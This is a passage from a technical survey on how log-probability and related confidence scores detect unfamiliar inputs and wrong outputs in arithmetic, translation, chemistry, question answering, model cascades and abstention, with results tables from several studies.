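Log-probability is well suited to arithmetic, but distance-based tests are harder to use there. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that unrelated problems can have the same answer, as with the sum 1 + 3 and the integral of x from 1 to 3, which both equal 4. In one set of easy arithmetic answers, they counted only 14 distinct tokens among more than 16,000. Hidden states computed from such outputs can't differ much.

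Distances between inputs can also be misleading. In a small example with a general-purpose text model, "2+3+4=?" was more similar to "x^2\*y^3\*x^4=?" than to "8-0+9=?", another simple arithmetic problem.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on MultiArith, a set of simple word problems, and tested them on five fields of competition mathematics (a far shift) and five other sets of word problems (a near shift). The table gives average AUROCs.

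| Score | Llama 2 7B, far | Llama 2 7B, near | GPT-2 XL, far | GPT-2 XL, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Mahalanobis distance, input | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Mahalanobis distance, output | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Trajectory volatility | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

With the larger model, perplexity beat both distances on the far shift, so the ranking from summarization doesn't hold for every task. But perplexity still detected nearby problems poorly. With the same model, a threshold that caught 95% of them would also reject 86% of the familiar problems. The formula solver could have the same trouble, because its threshold also has to catch inputs that differ only slightly from familiar ones.

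Trajectory volatility, the new score, looks at how the hidden states change from layer to layer. For each layer l, it averages the hidden states over the output tokens and computes the Mahalanobis distance f_l to the training data at that layer. The score is the average change between neighboring layers:

S = (1/L) · Σ_l |f_l − f_{l−1}|

In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the hidden states for familiar problems changed most in the layers just after the 20th and then settled, while those for unfamiliar problems kept changing until the end. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the model finishing the familiar problems early. The method needs all the hidden states. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because MultiArith has only 600 problems, of which 240 served as the familiar test set.

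### What counts as familiar to a model trained on the web

In most of these tests, an input counts as familiar if it is drawn from the fine-tuning data. Even then the distinction is imprecise, because the pretrained model behind a summarizer of BBC articles was already trained on a great deal of other text. For a general language model trained on much of the web, it is hard to say which inputs, if any, would be unfamiliar.

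Hofmann and colleagues define an input as out-of-distribution if its probability under the training distribution is below some small number ε. Web-scale training data contains almost every kind of text, but almost no long prompt appears in it word for word, so whether a prompt counts as out-of-distribution depends heavily on the choice of ε. They add that the definition is hard to apply because companies keep their training data secret and train models in several phases, each with its own data. For example, clinical notes might be common in a model's pretraining data but absent from the examples used to teach it to follow instructions.

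One way around this is to use a model whose training data is public. Hofmann and colleagues took Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on a public collection called the Pile, and tested it on five other collections. The perplexity of the input text distinguished the Pile from tweets almost perfectly (0.99) and did fairly well on clinical notes (0.86) and articles about long Covid (0.90). It was weak on posts from the forum 4chan (0.65) and no better than guessing on companies' annual reports (0.48). Its average was 0.78, compared with 0.68 for the plain Mahalanobis distance. These tests used the probability of the input, so they don't show how well the probability of an output would work.

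Darrin and colleagues had BLOOMZ, a multilingual model without dedicated German training data, translate sentences into English, and tried to detect which ones were German. Length-normalized log-probability had an AUROC of 0.54, and the best detection score reached only 0.71.

Wang and colleagues couldn't inspect Llama 2's training data, so they counted a dataset as out-of-distribution if its problems were beyond the base model's ability. This is practical, but it doesn't separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, so a score could do well on the test by detecting difficulty alone.

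Zhang and colleagues suggest treating the fine-tuning data as familiar and using the base model to represent all other inputs. This suits a model with a narrow task. A company that uses a general model to summarize contracts can define familiar inputs as the contracts it tuned and tested the system on, and it can use the test contracts as the held-out set for choosing a threshold. A general assistant has no clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so its developers have more reason to test directly whether the score detects wrong answers.

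All these experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, most with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Two nearly identical translation models produced AUROCs of 0.34 and 0.91 on the same software texts, so the figures are weak evidence about how the score behaves in current models.

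## Tests as a detector of wrong outputs

When all the inputs are familiar, a test of the score measures only how well the score finds errors. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins ran such a test on a German-English translation model. They trained the model on two thirds of 5.8 million sentence pairs and held out the rest, of which about 1.3 million remained after filtering.

### Hallucinated translations

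Guerreiro and colleagues were looking for hallucinations, which they define as translations detached from the source sentence. A mistranslated name doesn't count, because the translator was at least attempting the right content. They distinguish three types:

| Type | What the German sentence is about | Translation | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory | The definition of "aporia" | "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." | 86 |
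| Strongly detached | Stockholm's expensive bus and subway tickets | A sentence about a centrally located hotel near the station | 90 |
| Fully detached | Moving into a room and admiring the view | "The staff were very friendly and helpful." | 118 |

Hallucinations are too rare to find by reading random translations. Earlier work had reported rates of 0.2% to 2%, and the researchers expected their translator to be near the low end, so they ran several detectors on all the held-out sentences. For each continuous score, they took the 250 worst-scoring translations and a random 250 from the worst 0.4% (about 5,000 translations). Of the resulting 3,415 translations, professional translators judged 2,048 correct, found lesser errors in 1,073, and marked 294 as hallucinations.

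Length-normalized log-probability found more hallucinations than any other detector that needs no reference translation. It performed about as well as COMET, a trained quality measure that compares each translation with a human one. COMET-QE, which needs no reference, was good at finding lesser errors but found fewer than half as many hallucinations. A counter of repeated phrases flagged 32 translations, all oscillatory hallucinations, but missed the other 54 of that type.

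The annotators only read translations that at least one detector had flagged. Any hallucination that no detector flagged would be missing from the dataset, so the results don't show what share of all hallucinations log-probability detects.

Across all detectors, 60% of the flagged translations were correct. Log-probability did better, but 33% of a sample of 200 translations it flagged were correct. The true share may be higher, because the dataset over-represents the very lowest scores.

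Some false alarms are unavoidable because hallucinations are rare. If 0.2% of the 1.3 million translations were hallucinations, there would be 2,600, but a threshold at the lowest 0.4% flags 5,200. Even with a perfect ranking, half of the flagged translations would not be hallucinations. The result is better for a user who also wants to catch lesser errors, since two thirds of the sampled translations had some error.

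Setting the threshold takes much less data than searching for hallucinations did. Guerreiro and colleagues got very similar results when they set it from 10,000 clean sentences, which leaves about 40 scores below the cut-off.

### Repairing the flagged translations

Discarding every flagged translation would waste the correct third. Guerreiro and colleagues instead tried to replace each one with something better:

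1. Flag a translation if its length-normalized log-probability is below the threshold.
2. Generate ten new translations of the same sentence, each time with random parts of the network switched off.
3. Score the new translations with COMET-QE and keep the best one.

On the sample of 200, this raised the share of correct translations from 33% to 85% and cut the number of hallucinations to about a third. Nearly all the correct translations stayed correct, so a false alarm does little harm beyond using extra computation. If the system flags 0.4% of its translations, generating ten alternatives for each flagged one increases the number of translations it produces by only about 4%.

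The repair works because most hallucinations are unstable. A small random change to the network usually produces a sensible translation, which the researchers take as evidence that the original hallucination was mostly due to chance. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair. They often contained long phrases that are common in the training data, although only 4 of 44 distinct ones were exact copies of training translations.

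COMET-QE chose better replacements than log-probability did, despite being a poor detector of hallucinations. This is possible because choosing a replacement only requires picking out a good translation among ten, while detecting hallucinations requires ranking bad translations by how bad they are.

### Later comparisons in translation

The annotated dataset gave later researchers a way to compare detectors. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, used it to test a score based on attention, the weights that determine how much each source word contributes to each word of the translation. Averaging these weights over the translation gives a distribution π over the n source tokens. One of their scores is its distance from an even spread:

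distance = ½ Σ_i |π_i − 1/n|

For a source sentence of four tokens, weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 give a distance of 0.10. If the translator ignores the sentence and puts 0.94 of the weight on the final period and 0.02 on each of the other three tokens, the distance is 0.69.

An uneven spread isn't always a bad sign, so a second score compares the distribution with those of up to 1,000 good translations of similar length. It uses the optimal-transport distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the weight moved times the distance it moves. The score is the average distance to the four closest matches. The combined detector uses the first score for extreme cases and the second for the rest.

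The table compares it with log-probability and two detectors that require separate models. CometKiwi, which was trained on over a million human ratings, estimates translation quality. LaBSE measures how close in meaning two sentences in different languages are. The first four columns of figures show AUROCs, and the last shows the share of non-hallucinated translations flagged at a threshold that catches 90% of hallucinations.

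| Detector | All types | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized log-probability | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 59% |
| Optimal transport, combined | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 48% |
| CometKiwi | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 54% |
| LaBSE | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 27% |

Log-probability detects fully detached hallucinations very well but is much weaker on oscillatory ones. This may be because a phrase that has already appeared twice is easy to predict a third time, so the repeated tokens get high probabilities and raise the sequence's average log-probability.

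The false-alarm rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use. The translations in this dataset that aren't hallucinations were included because some detector flagged them, and about a third of them contain other errors. A random sample of translations would include far more easy cases.

A newer comparison is less favorable to log-probability. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, studied translation into English from Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka with little training data. They created errors through edits such as swapping names, changing numbers and replacing words with their opposites, then trained a detector on the results. On new sentences with the same kinds of errors, the trained detector had an AUROC of 0.972, compared with 0.880 for sequence log-probability and 0.882 for LaBSE. When they tuned a weighted combination of the three, the best weight for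 log-probability was zero.

Both figures are probably higher than they would be for real errors. The translator was scoring text that it hadn't written. A changed number may get a low probability because the translator would never have produced it, whereas a real hallucination is text to which the translator itself assigned a high probability. The trained detector had also learned from the same kinds of edits. A version trained without the Sinhala sentences still reached 0.850, so many of the errors could be detected from the English text alone.

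Obeysekara and Jayatilleke also ran the detector on real output from eight translation systems, but they had no human judgments of which translations were wrong. Depending on the system, 55% to 67% of the flagged translations were among the 30% with the lowest log-probability. That is about twice the share expected by chance, but at least a third of the suspected errors were outside that lowest 30%. Length may explain part of the overlap, because longer translations tend to have lower summed log-probabilities and the detector flags a translation if it flags any of its tokens.

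### Chemical reactions

Predicting the product of a chemical reaction resembles translation, except that there is usually only one recorded answer. Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text in a notation called SMILES, in which ethanol is CCO. The Molecular Transformer (Schwaller, Laino and colleagues, 2019) reads the starting molecules in this notation and writes the product. It multiplies the probabilities of the output tokens to get a confidence score, and the logarithm of that score is the sequence log-probability.

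The score separated right predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.89 on reactions extracted from patents. The paper's abstract calls this "89% accurate", which is misleading because the model predicted 88.6% of these products correctly. A rule that accepted every prediction would also be right almost 89% of the time, but its AUROC would be only 0.5. The true AUROC may be somewhat higher, because some recorded answers are wrong. In one reaction counted as an error, the patent's product was missing a carbon atom.

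The correlation between confidence and output length was only 0.06, even though summing log-probabilities could have penalized large molecules. This is probably because most of the product is already present in the starting molecules. The model can copy those parts with little uncertainty, so the score depends mainly on the few tokens that describe what changed.

The score stopped separating good predictions from bad ones when the model was trained with label smoothing, a technique from machine translation. Training normally pushes the probability of each correct token toward 1, while label smoothing spreads a little of that target probability over all the other tokens. A smoothing value of just 0.01 was enough to cause this, even though accuracy on the validation set rose slightly, from 87.28% to 87.44%.

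Schwaller and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to be less confident. Length could make the effect worse. If a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to each token it is sure of, an output in which it is sure of every token scores 0.67 at 40 tokens and 0.45 at 80. Whatever the cause, a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the model whose score was useless for detecting wrong outputs.

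Accuracy drops on unfamiliar chemistry. Schwaller and colleagues tested a version of the model on patents from a later year. It predicted the correct product for 87.6% of the reactions whose type a classification program recognized, but for only 46.3% of the others. Many of the unrecognized reactions also contain transcription errors, so unfamiliarity accounts for only part of the gap.

In *Challenging reaction prediction models to generalize to novel chemistry*, Bradshaw, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated these effects more carefully with a very similar model. Its accuracy was 65% when they split the reactions into training and test sets at random, 58% when they kept all reactions from the same document in the same set, and 55% when they did this for all reactions from the same author. They also tested models on the Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, which chemists first reported in 1994. A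 model trained on patents up to 1996 had only one example of it and predicted 5.2% of these reactions correctly. Models trained on later patents, with many more examples, predicted over 60% correctly.

In *Mechanistic Reaction Prediction via Discrete Flow Matching on Graph-Structured Electron Occupation* (2026), the Molecular Transformer's accuracy also fell rapidly as the target molecules got heavier. In one example, the reaction was simple, but the model wrote the large ring-shaped molecule incorrectly.

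These results concern accuracy, whereas the AUROC of 0.89 comes from familiar reactions. A fall in accuracy can raise the error rate among accepted predictions even if the score separates right predictions from wrong ones as well as before. Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of right predictions and 10% of wrong ones. For 1,000 familiar reactions with 88.6% accuracy, it accepts about 709 right predictions and 11 wrong ones, an error rate of 1.6%. For 1,000 unfamiliar reactions with 5.2% accuracy, it accepts about 42 right predictions and 95 wrong ones, an error rate of about 70%. To keep the error rate low, the threshold would have to reject nearly all the unfamiliar reactions, so their scores would have to be much lower.

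### Question answering on new domains

In question answering, a fall in accuracy often comes with overconfidence. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The model answers by selecting a span of the passage, so its confidence is the softmax probability of that span rather than a product over generated tokens. They tested it on mixtures of half SQuAD questions and half questions from one of five other datasets, which included news articles and trivia.

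The model was more overconfident on the new domains than on SQuAD, which distorted the ranking of answers by confidence. Suppose SQuAD answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right 75% of the time, while trivia answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right only 60% of the time. Any single threshold that accepts these SQuAD answers also accepts the less accurate trivia answers. To reach a given accuracy, the threshold has to be so high that it rejects many correct answers.

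Rejecting every question from a new domain would avoid this but discard many correct answers. Kamath and colleagues instead trained a calibrator, a small model that predicts whether an answer is right. Its inputs are the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest softmax probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one of the other datasets, then tested it on a third dataset, from a domain not in its training data.

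The table shows coverage at two fixed levels of accuracy, averaged over all 20 pairs of datasets.

| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Same, with the other dataset added to the model's training data | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the other dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
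| Softmax probability averaged over 30 runs with random parts switched off | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Perfect ranking of the original model's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

At 80% accuracy, the model can answer about 630 more of the 8,000 test questions with the calibrator than with softmax probability. A calibrator trained on SQuAD alone achieves more than half of that gain, so examples from another domain help but aren't essential. Averaging over 30 runs without any calibrator does slightly better but takes 30 times as much computation.

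The last row shows how much a better score could still gain. At 80% accuracy, the calibrator closes about 29% of the gap between the softmax probability and a perfect ranking, but at 90% it closes only 18%. A strict accuracy target depends on the ranking of the most confident answers, and that part of the ranking still contains many errors.

### Language models at strict error targets

The same weakness appears in newer language models. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on general trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and open-ended medical exam questions (MedicalQA). They evaluated length-normalized log-probability, semantic entropy and a correctness probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden state just before it answers and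 predicts whether the answer will be right. The probe needs labeled examples, and they used about 700 per model and dataset.

| Score, average AUROC over four models | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized log-probability | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Correctness probe | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Log-probability was the weakest of the three on every dataset. Adding it to the probe raised the probe's average AUROC by at most 0.005. Summed log-probability might have done better than the per-token average used here, since length normalization hurt performance in G-NLL's question-answering tests.

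A threshold on semantic entropy can't separate right answers from wrong ones when they have the same entropy. For Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, the sampled answers to a question often all had the same meaning, which gives a semantic entropy of zero, even when that answer was wrong. Suppose 200 answers have an entropy of zero and 30 of them are wrong. The strictest threshold that accepts any answers accepts all 200, so rejecting every other question still leaves an error rate of 15%. The correctness probe gave Qwen3 4B's zero-entropy answers different scores, and often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

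Phillips and colleagues call this lower limit a risk floor. For Ministral 8B on BioASQ, rejecting answers by log-probability or semantic entropy brought the error rate below 15% only when the model answered very few questions. Combining either score with the probe lowered the floor.

They also measured how far the actual error rate was from its target, averaged over targets from 5% to 30%. With log-probability, the gap was 19 percentage points on TriviaQA and 28 on BioASQ, compared with 8 and 11 for semantic entropy.

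Not all of this gap is due to the score. Phillips and colleagues chose each threshold on only about 150 questions, taking the loosest one whose observed error rate met the target, without a margin for sampling error. If a threshold accepts 60 answers and 3 are wrong, it meets a 5% target, but the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is about 12%. The measure also counts a system that answers nothing as if it had answered everything. This inflates the gaps on MedicalQA, where the models got at most 23% of the questions right and some systems abstained on every question. A medical system with a strict target may be right to do so.

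Results also varied widely between models. On the same TriviaQA questions, log-probability had an AUROC of 0.78 for Ministral 8B but 0.50, no better than guessing, for Gemma 3 4B. For Ministral, it tracked the error targets about as well as semantic entropy did. These models are small, and Phillips and colleagues caution that larger ones may fail differently.

### How the choice of judge changes the ranking

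These figures all depend on how researchers decide which answers are wrong. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, compared word-overlap measures with several language models acting as judges. The judges often disagreed with the overlap measures, and the uncertainty method that ranked best under one way of judging answers could rank much lower under another.

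Random mistakes by the judge are not the main problem. If it mislabels each answer with probability p, independently of everything else, and there are equally many right and wrong answers, the AUROC becomes

AUROC with noise = (1 − 2p) · AUROC + p

If 10% of labels are wrong at random, AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.75 fall to 0.74 and 0.70, but their order stays the same. Biased mistakes, such as marking correct long answers wrong, can change the order, and Santilli and colleagues warn that other biases could be harder to spot. For example, if one language model states its confidence in words and another judges the answer, both may respond to the same features of vocabulary or style.

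Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how much this could inflate a method's results by picking the judge most favorable to it. The table shows how often each method then ranked among the top three on question-answering tests, alongside its rank when they averaged over several language-model judges.

| Method | Average over judges | Most favorable judge |
|---|---|---|
| G-NLL (sequence log-probability of the greedy output) | 38% | 69% |
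| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Lowest token log-probability | 13% | 50% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 56% | 67% |

Methods based on one output's token probabilities gained the most. Three of the paper's authors had proposed G-NLL, so the result weakens the case for their method. Even a score that only counts an answer's tokens ranked in the top three in more than half of the tests under a favorable judge.

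Their remedy is to compute the AUROC separately with several judges and instructions, then average the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's measured performance could reach 0.04, as large as many differences papers report between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than ten added little benefit.

Where possible, it is better to use tasks that a program can check. Ielanskyi and colleagues used unit tests for code and exact rules for constrained writing, such as a required number of words. No method was best everywhere. G-NLL did well on code. Length normalization hurt in nearly every setting except detecting inputs with shuffled words, where it helped, as it did in Malinin and Gales's translation tests.

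### Where the score works and where it fails

Log-probability detects errors better when there is a single right answer, but that isn't enough. It was much worse at finding errors in trivia, where answers are short and definite, than in chemistry, where outputs are longer. One difference is that a chemical product or a translation can largely be worked out from the input, so a model that fails to follow the input has little basis for its next token. A trivia answer has to come from memory, and a model that has learned a false fact can give it as high a probability as a true one, with nothing in the question to contradict it.

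Output length affects the score mainly through the number of real choices the output contains. A long molecule copied from the input involves few choices, while a one-sentence answer to a trivia question can be worded in many ways. This would explain why length had almost no effect on the Molecular Transformer's score but a large effect on the scores of language models that answer in full sentences. Code is harder to explain this way, because many different programs can pass the same tests, yet G-NLL did well on it. However, it did well only relative to other methods, so the result may reflect how badly they did.

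The kind of error also matters. A fully detached hallucination is wrong from beginning to end, so it can lower the average log-probability far more than one wrong date does. Even with the same translator, a threshold that works well for catching nonsense could therefore fail to catch wrong numbers.

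## What a system does after a low score

After rejecting an output, a system can stop without an answer, try again, pass the input to another system or ask a person. The best choice depends on what each response costs and how often it produces a right answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs $50, a missing answer costs $10, and a rejected output has a 30% chance of being wrong. With invented figures for the alternatives, the expected costs are:

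| Response | Price | Chance of a wrong answer | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the output anyway | $0 | 30% | $15.00 |
| Stop | $10 | 0% | $10.00 |
| Try again | $0.01 | 25% | $12.51 |
| Ask a larger model | $0.10 | 8% | $4.10 |
| Ask a person | $5 | 0% | $5.00 |

These error rates must be measured on the rejected inputs, which are usually harder than average. If the larger model were wrong on 10% of them instead of 8%, asking a person would be cheaper.

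Trying again helps only if the second attempt can differ from the first. It could in the repair of hallucinated translations, but a model that always picks the most probable token will produce the same output again for the same input.

### Falling back on a symbolic parser

A fallback is most useful if it fails on different inputs from the main system. *Neural-Symbolic Inference for Robust Autoregressive Graph Parsing via Compositional Uncertainty Quantification* (Lin, Liu and Shang, 2023) combines two semantic parsers that fail on different inputs. A semantic parser turns a sentence into a graph of its meaning, with nodes for things and actions and edges for relations such as who wants what. The neural parser, a T5 model fine-tuned on *Wall Street Journal* text, writes the graph as a string of tokens. The symbolic parser, ACE, applies a large hand-built grammar of English and returns nothing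 if the grammar doesn't fit the sentence.

Lin and colleagues computed a probability for each node and edge by combining the neural parser's five best outputs. They checked these probabilities on two out-of-distribution text collections, excluding the majority of predictions, whose probabilities were close to 1. In the groups with the lowest probabilities, the neural parser was right less than 50% of the time and the symbolic parser more than 90%. Low probability therefore indicated errors on unfamiliar text, and the symbolic parser could correct most of them.

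To choose between candidates for a node or edge v, the combined system computes

score = α · log p(v) + (1 − α) · log p₀(v)

Here p(v) is the neural parser's probability. Apart from a constant, log p₀(v) is 1 if v appears in the symbolic parser's graph and 0 if it doesn't. The weight α is close to 1 when the neural parser's confidence is high and falls as its confidence falls. Suppose the neural parser gives two labels probabilities of 0.55 and 0.40, only the second appears in the symbolic graph, and α is 0.6. The scores are −0.36 and −0.15, so the system picks the second label.

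The table shows how closely each parser's graphs matched the correct ones, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match.

| Text | Neural | Symbolic | Symbolic, where it finds a parse | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* (familiar) | 96.6 | 87.1 | 90.9 | 96.8 |
| Wikipedia | 90.1 | 80.3 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| Customer emails | 93.2 | 97.3 | 98.4 | 97.4 |
| Meeting and hotel scheduling | 90.1 | 95.2 | 97.6 | 96.4 |
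| Average of seven unfamiliar collections | 91.5 | 92.6 | 95.1 | 94.6 |

On unfamiliar text, combining the two parsers removed over a third of the neural parser's remaining error. An earlier method that weighed the parsers once per sentence averaged 93.6, so it helps to know which part of an output is doubtful, and a single sequence log-probability doesn't show that.

A simpler rule, using the symbolic parser whenever it finds a parse and the neural parser otherwise, might do about as well on unfamiliar text but would score several points lower on *Wall Street Journal* text. The combined system avoids that loss without requiring anyone to label where each sentence came from. Its main drawback is that it needs a second parser, whose grammar took years of work. Lin and colleagues know of no other popular meaning representation with both a strong symbolic parser and realistic out-of-distribution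 tests.

### Asking the user to confirm

If software will act on the output, the system can ask the user to check it first. *Did You Mean...?* (Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, 2023) describes a parser that turns requests to a digital assistant into small programs. Each program's score is its lowest token probability. Few users can read these programs, so when the score is low, a second model translates the program back into English and the system asks the user whether this is what they meant.

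The test used 100 requests with scores below 0.6, a range chosen to include many mistakes. Three people judged each paraphrase, and the majority judgment was final.

| Policy | Programs run | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 100 | 33 | 67 |
| Reject scores below 0.40 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Run if the user confirms | 68 | 31 | 37 |
| If the user confirms, parse the paraphrase and run the result | 68 | 40 | 28 |

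The threshold prevented 51 of the 67 wrong programs from running, but it also blocked 17 of the 33 right ones. Users confirmed 31 of the 33 right programs, so asking them avoided most false rejections. They were much worse at catching errors and confirmed 37 of the 67 wrong programs, partly because slightly different programs can have the same English paraphrase.

Parsing the paraphrase instead of the original request gave the best results, and it even produced more correct programs than running every output did. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme expected retrying with a changed input to help by removing typos and odd phrasing.

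Confirming a paraphrase takes less effort than rewording a request. Choosing from a list of paraphrases worked less well. In a separate test on 100 requests, people choosing from a list corrected five wrong programs but replaced four correct ones with wrong ones.

### Passing hard inputs to a larger model

In a model cascade, a small language model answers first and the system defers to a larger one if the small model's score is low. If the small model costs c₁ per input, the large one c₂, and the system defers a fraction D of inputs, the average cost is

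c₁ + D · c₂

If the small model costs 1 unit per input and the large model costs 10, a cascade that defers 20% of inputs to the large model costs 3 units per input on average. Above 90% deferral, the cascade costs more than using the large model alone.

Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, compared rules for deferring from a small FLAN-T5 model to a larger one. As in other studies, using the sum of the token log-probabilities deferred too many long outputs, and using the average deferred too many short ones. They therefore tried quantiles of the log-probabilities, from the minimum to the 0.8 quantile.

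A few unlikely tokens can dominate the sum or average of a sequence's token log-probabilities but have little effect on a quantile. Suppose one ten-token translation has nine tokens with probability 0.99 and one with 0.05, and another has ten tokens with probability 0.75. Their log-probabilities sum to −3.09 and −2.88, so a system that uses the sum or average defers the first translation before the second. The 0.4 quantile corresponds to a probability of 0.99 for the first and 0.75 for the second, so a system that uses it defers the second translation first. This order is better if the doubtful token in the first translation is only a choice between synonyms, but not if it is a name or a date.

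The table gives the cascade's output quality, averaged across all deferral rates. The values for random deferral follow from the percentage gains that Gupta and colleagues report.

| Task | Random | Sum | Average | Minimum | 0.4 quantile | 0.8 quantile | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference (MNLI) | 0.644 | 0.627 | 0.642 | 0.631 | 0.677 | 0.691 | 0.711 |
| TriviaQA | 0.084 | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
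| German-French translation | 0.390 | 0.390 | 0.392 | 0.391 | 0.396 | 0.401 | 0.404 |
| French-English translation | 0.601 | 0.618 | 0.595 | 0.618 | 0.595 | 0.614 | 0.619 |
| Questions in Swahili | 0.155 | 0.170 | 0.147 | 0.166 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.163 |

No single quantile works for every task. In French-English translation, the minimum flagged outputs with repetitions and unknown characters, while the 0.8 quantile flagged short, uncertain ones. For questions in Swahili, both higher quantiles did worse than deferring at random. *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models* (2024) found the 0.4 quantile comparable to other rules when one small model handled several tasks.

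On trivia, the sum also did worse than random deferral. This may be because a low score predicts that the small model is wrong, not that the large one is right. Both models failed on most of these questions, so sending the hardest ones to the large model probably rarely helped. The learned rule addresses this with a small network that takes the quantiles, the sum and the average as inputs. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the network learns to predict when the large model is right and the small one is wrong.

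### Stopping partway through an answer

All these responses come after the model has written its whole output, which is expensive for long chains of reasoning. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, let the system stop at any token. At each one, a small classifier reads the model's hidden state and estimates the value of continuing:

V_t = P(final answer is right | prompt and the first t tokens)

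The system stops when V_t, the estimated chance of success, falls below r, the reward for abstaining. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, so if r is 0.3, the system stops once V_t drops below 30%. The classifier learns from finished solutions, and every partial solution gets the label of its final answer. A running sequence log-probability would be a poor substitute because, unlike V_t, it can't recover after a bad stretch.

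Davidov and colleagues proved that, with exact values, this rule earns at least as much on average as never abstaining or deciding from the prompt alone. However, the rule can still stop too soon. Suppose V_t is 0.28 and r is 0.3, but after another 50 tokens the chance of success will be either 90% (with probability 0.25) or about 7%. Stopping now earns 0.3, while waiting and then stopping only in the bad case earns an average of 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45. Davidov and colleagues therefore need an extra condition to compare the rule with ones that decide at a fixed later point. The condition holds if solutions that fall below r don't recover by that point.

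Two small language models were tested on school math problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (OlympiadBench). On GSM8K, accuracy among the answers given rose from 87–88% to 92% when the system abstained on 10% of problems, and to 99% when it abstained on 90%. The table shows the OlympiadBench results at 90% abstention.

| Model | Accuracy without abstaining | Stopping at any token | Best method that decides at one fixed point |
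|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 64% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 91% | 75% |

Such a high abstention rate discards many right answers. Phi-3-mini could solve 16% of the problems, but the system gave right answers to only about 6%.

Deciding before the model writes anything saves the most tokens, since a rejected problem then uses none. Stopping midway kept 63% to 86% of those savings when the system abstained on 10% of problems, and 92% to 95% when it abstained on 90%. If all solutions were equally long, stopping midway would reduce total tokens by about 6% to 9% in the first case and 83% to 86% in the second. Applying a threshold to finished outputs saves no tokens, but the decision can be based on the whole solution. The comparisons cover only decisions made before or during writing, so they don't show how much accuracy is lost by deciding before the solution is finished.

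### Training the model to abstain

Instead of applying a threshold from outside, developers can train a model to reply "I don't know". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared the two approaches at the same coverage. They split the selective risk at coverage c into three parts:

risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis

r₀ is the original model's error rate. G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrects, divided by the number of answers given. G_dis is the share of abstentions where the original answer was wrong.

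Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a threshold withholds 300 answers, 240 of them wrong. The risk (the error rate among the remaining answers) is 260/700, or 37%. Suppose a trained model also withholds 300 answers, 240 of them wrong, but answers a net 35 more of the remaining questions correctly. Its risk is 225/700, or 32%. The two systems are equally good at choosing when to abstain, so the trained model's lower risk comes entirely from better answers.

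Zhang and colleagues tested TruthRL, a training method that gives a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Across three language models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions replaced wrong answers. The figure was 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy, but only 59.5% for a threshold on length-normalized log-probability. A developer who compared TruthRL only with log-probability would therefore wrongly conclude that a model has to learn when to abstain.

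Zhang and colleagues then trained the same models only to answer correctly and put a threshold on a correctness probe. At matched coverage, this approach's average risk was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than that of two other abstention-training methods. The advantage over TruthRL came from Qwen3-8B, and on the other two models the threshold was slightly worse on average.

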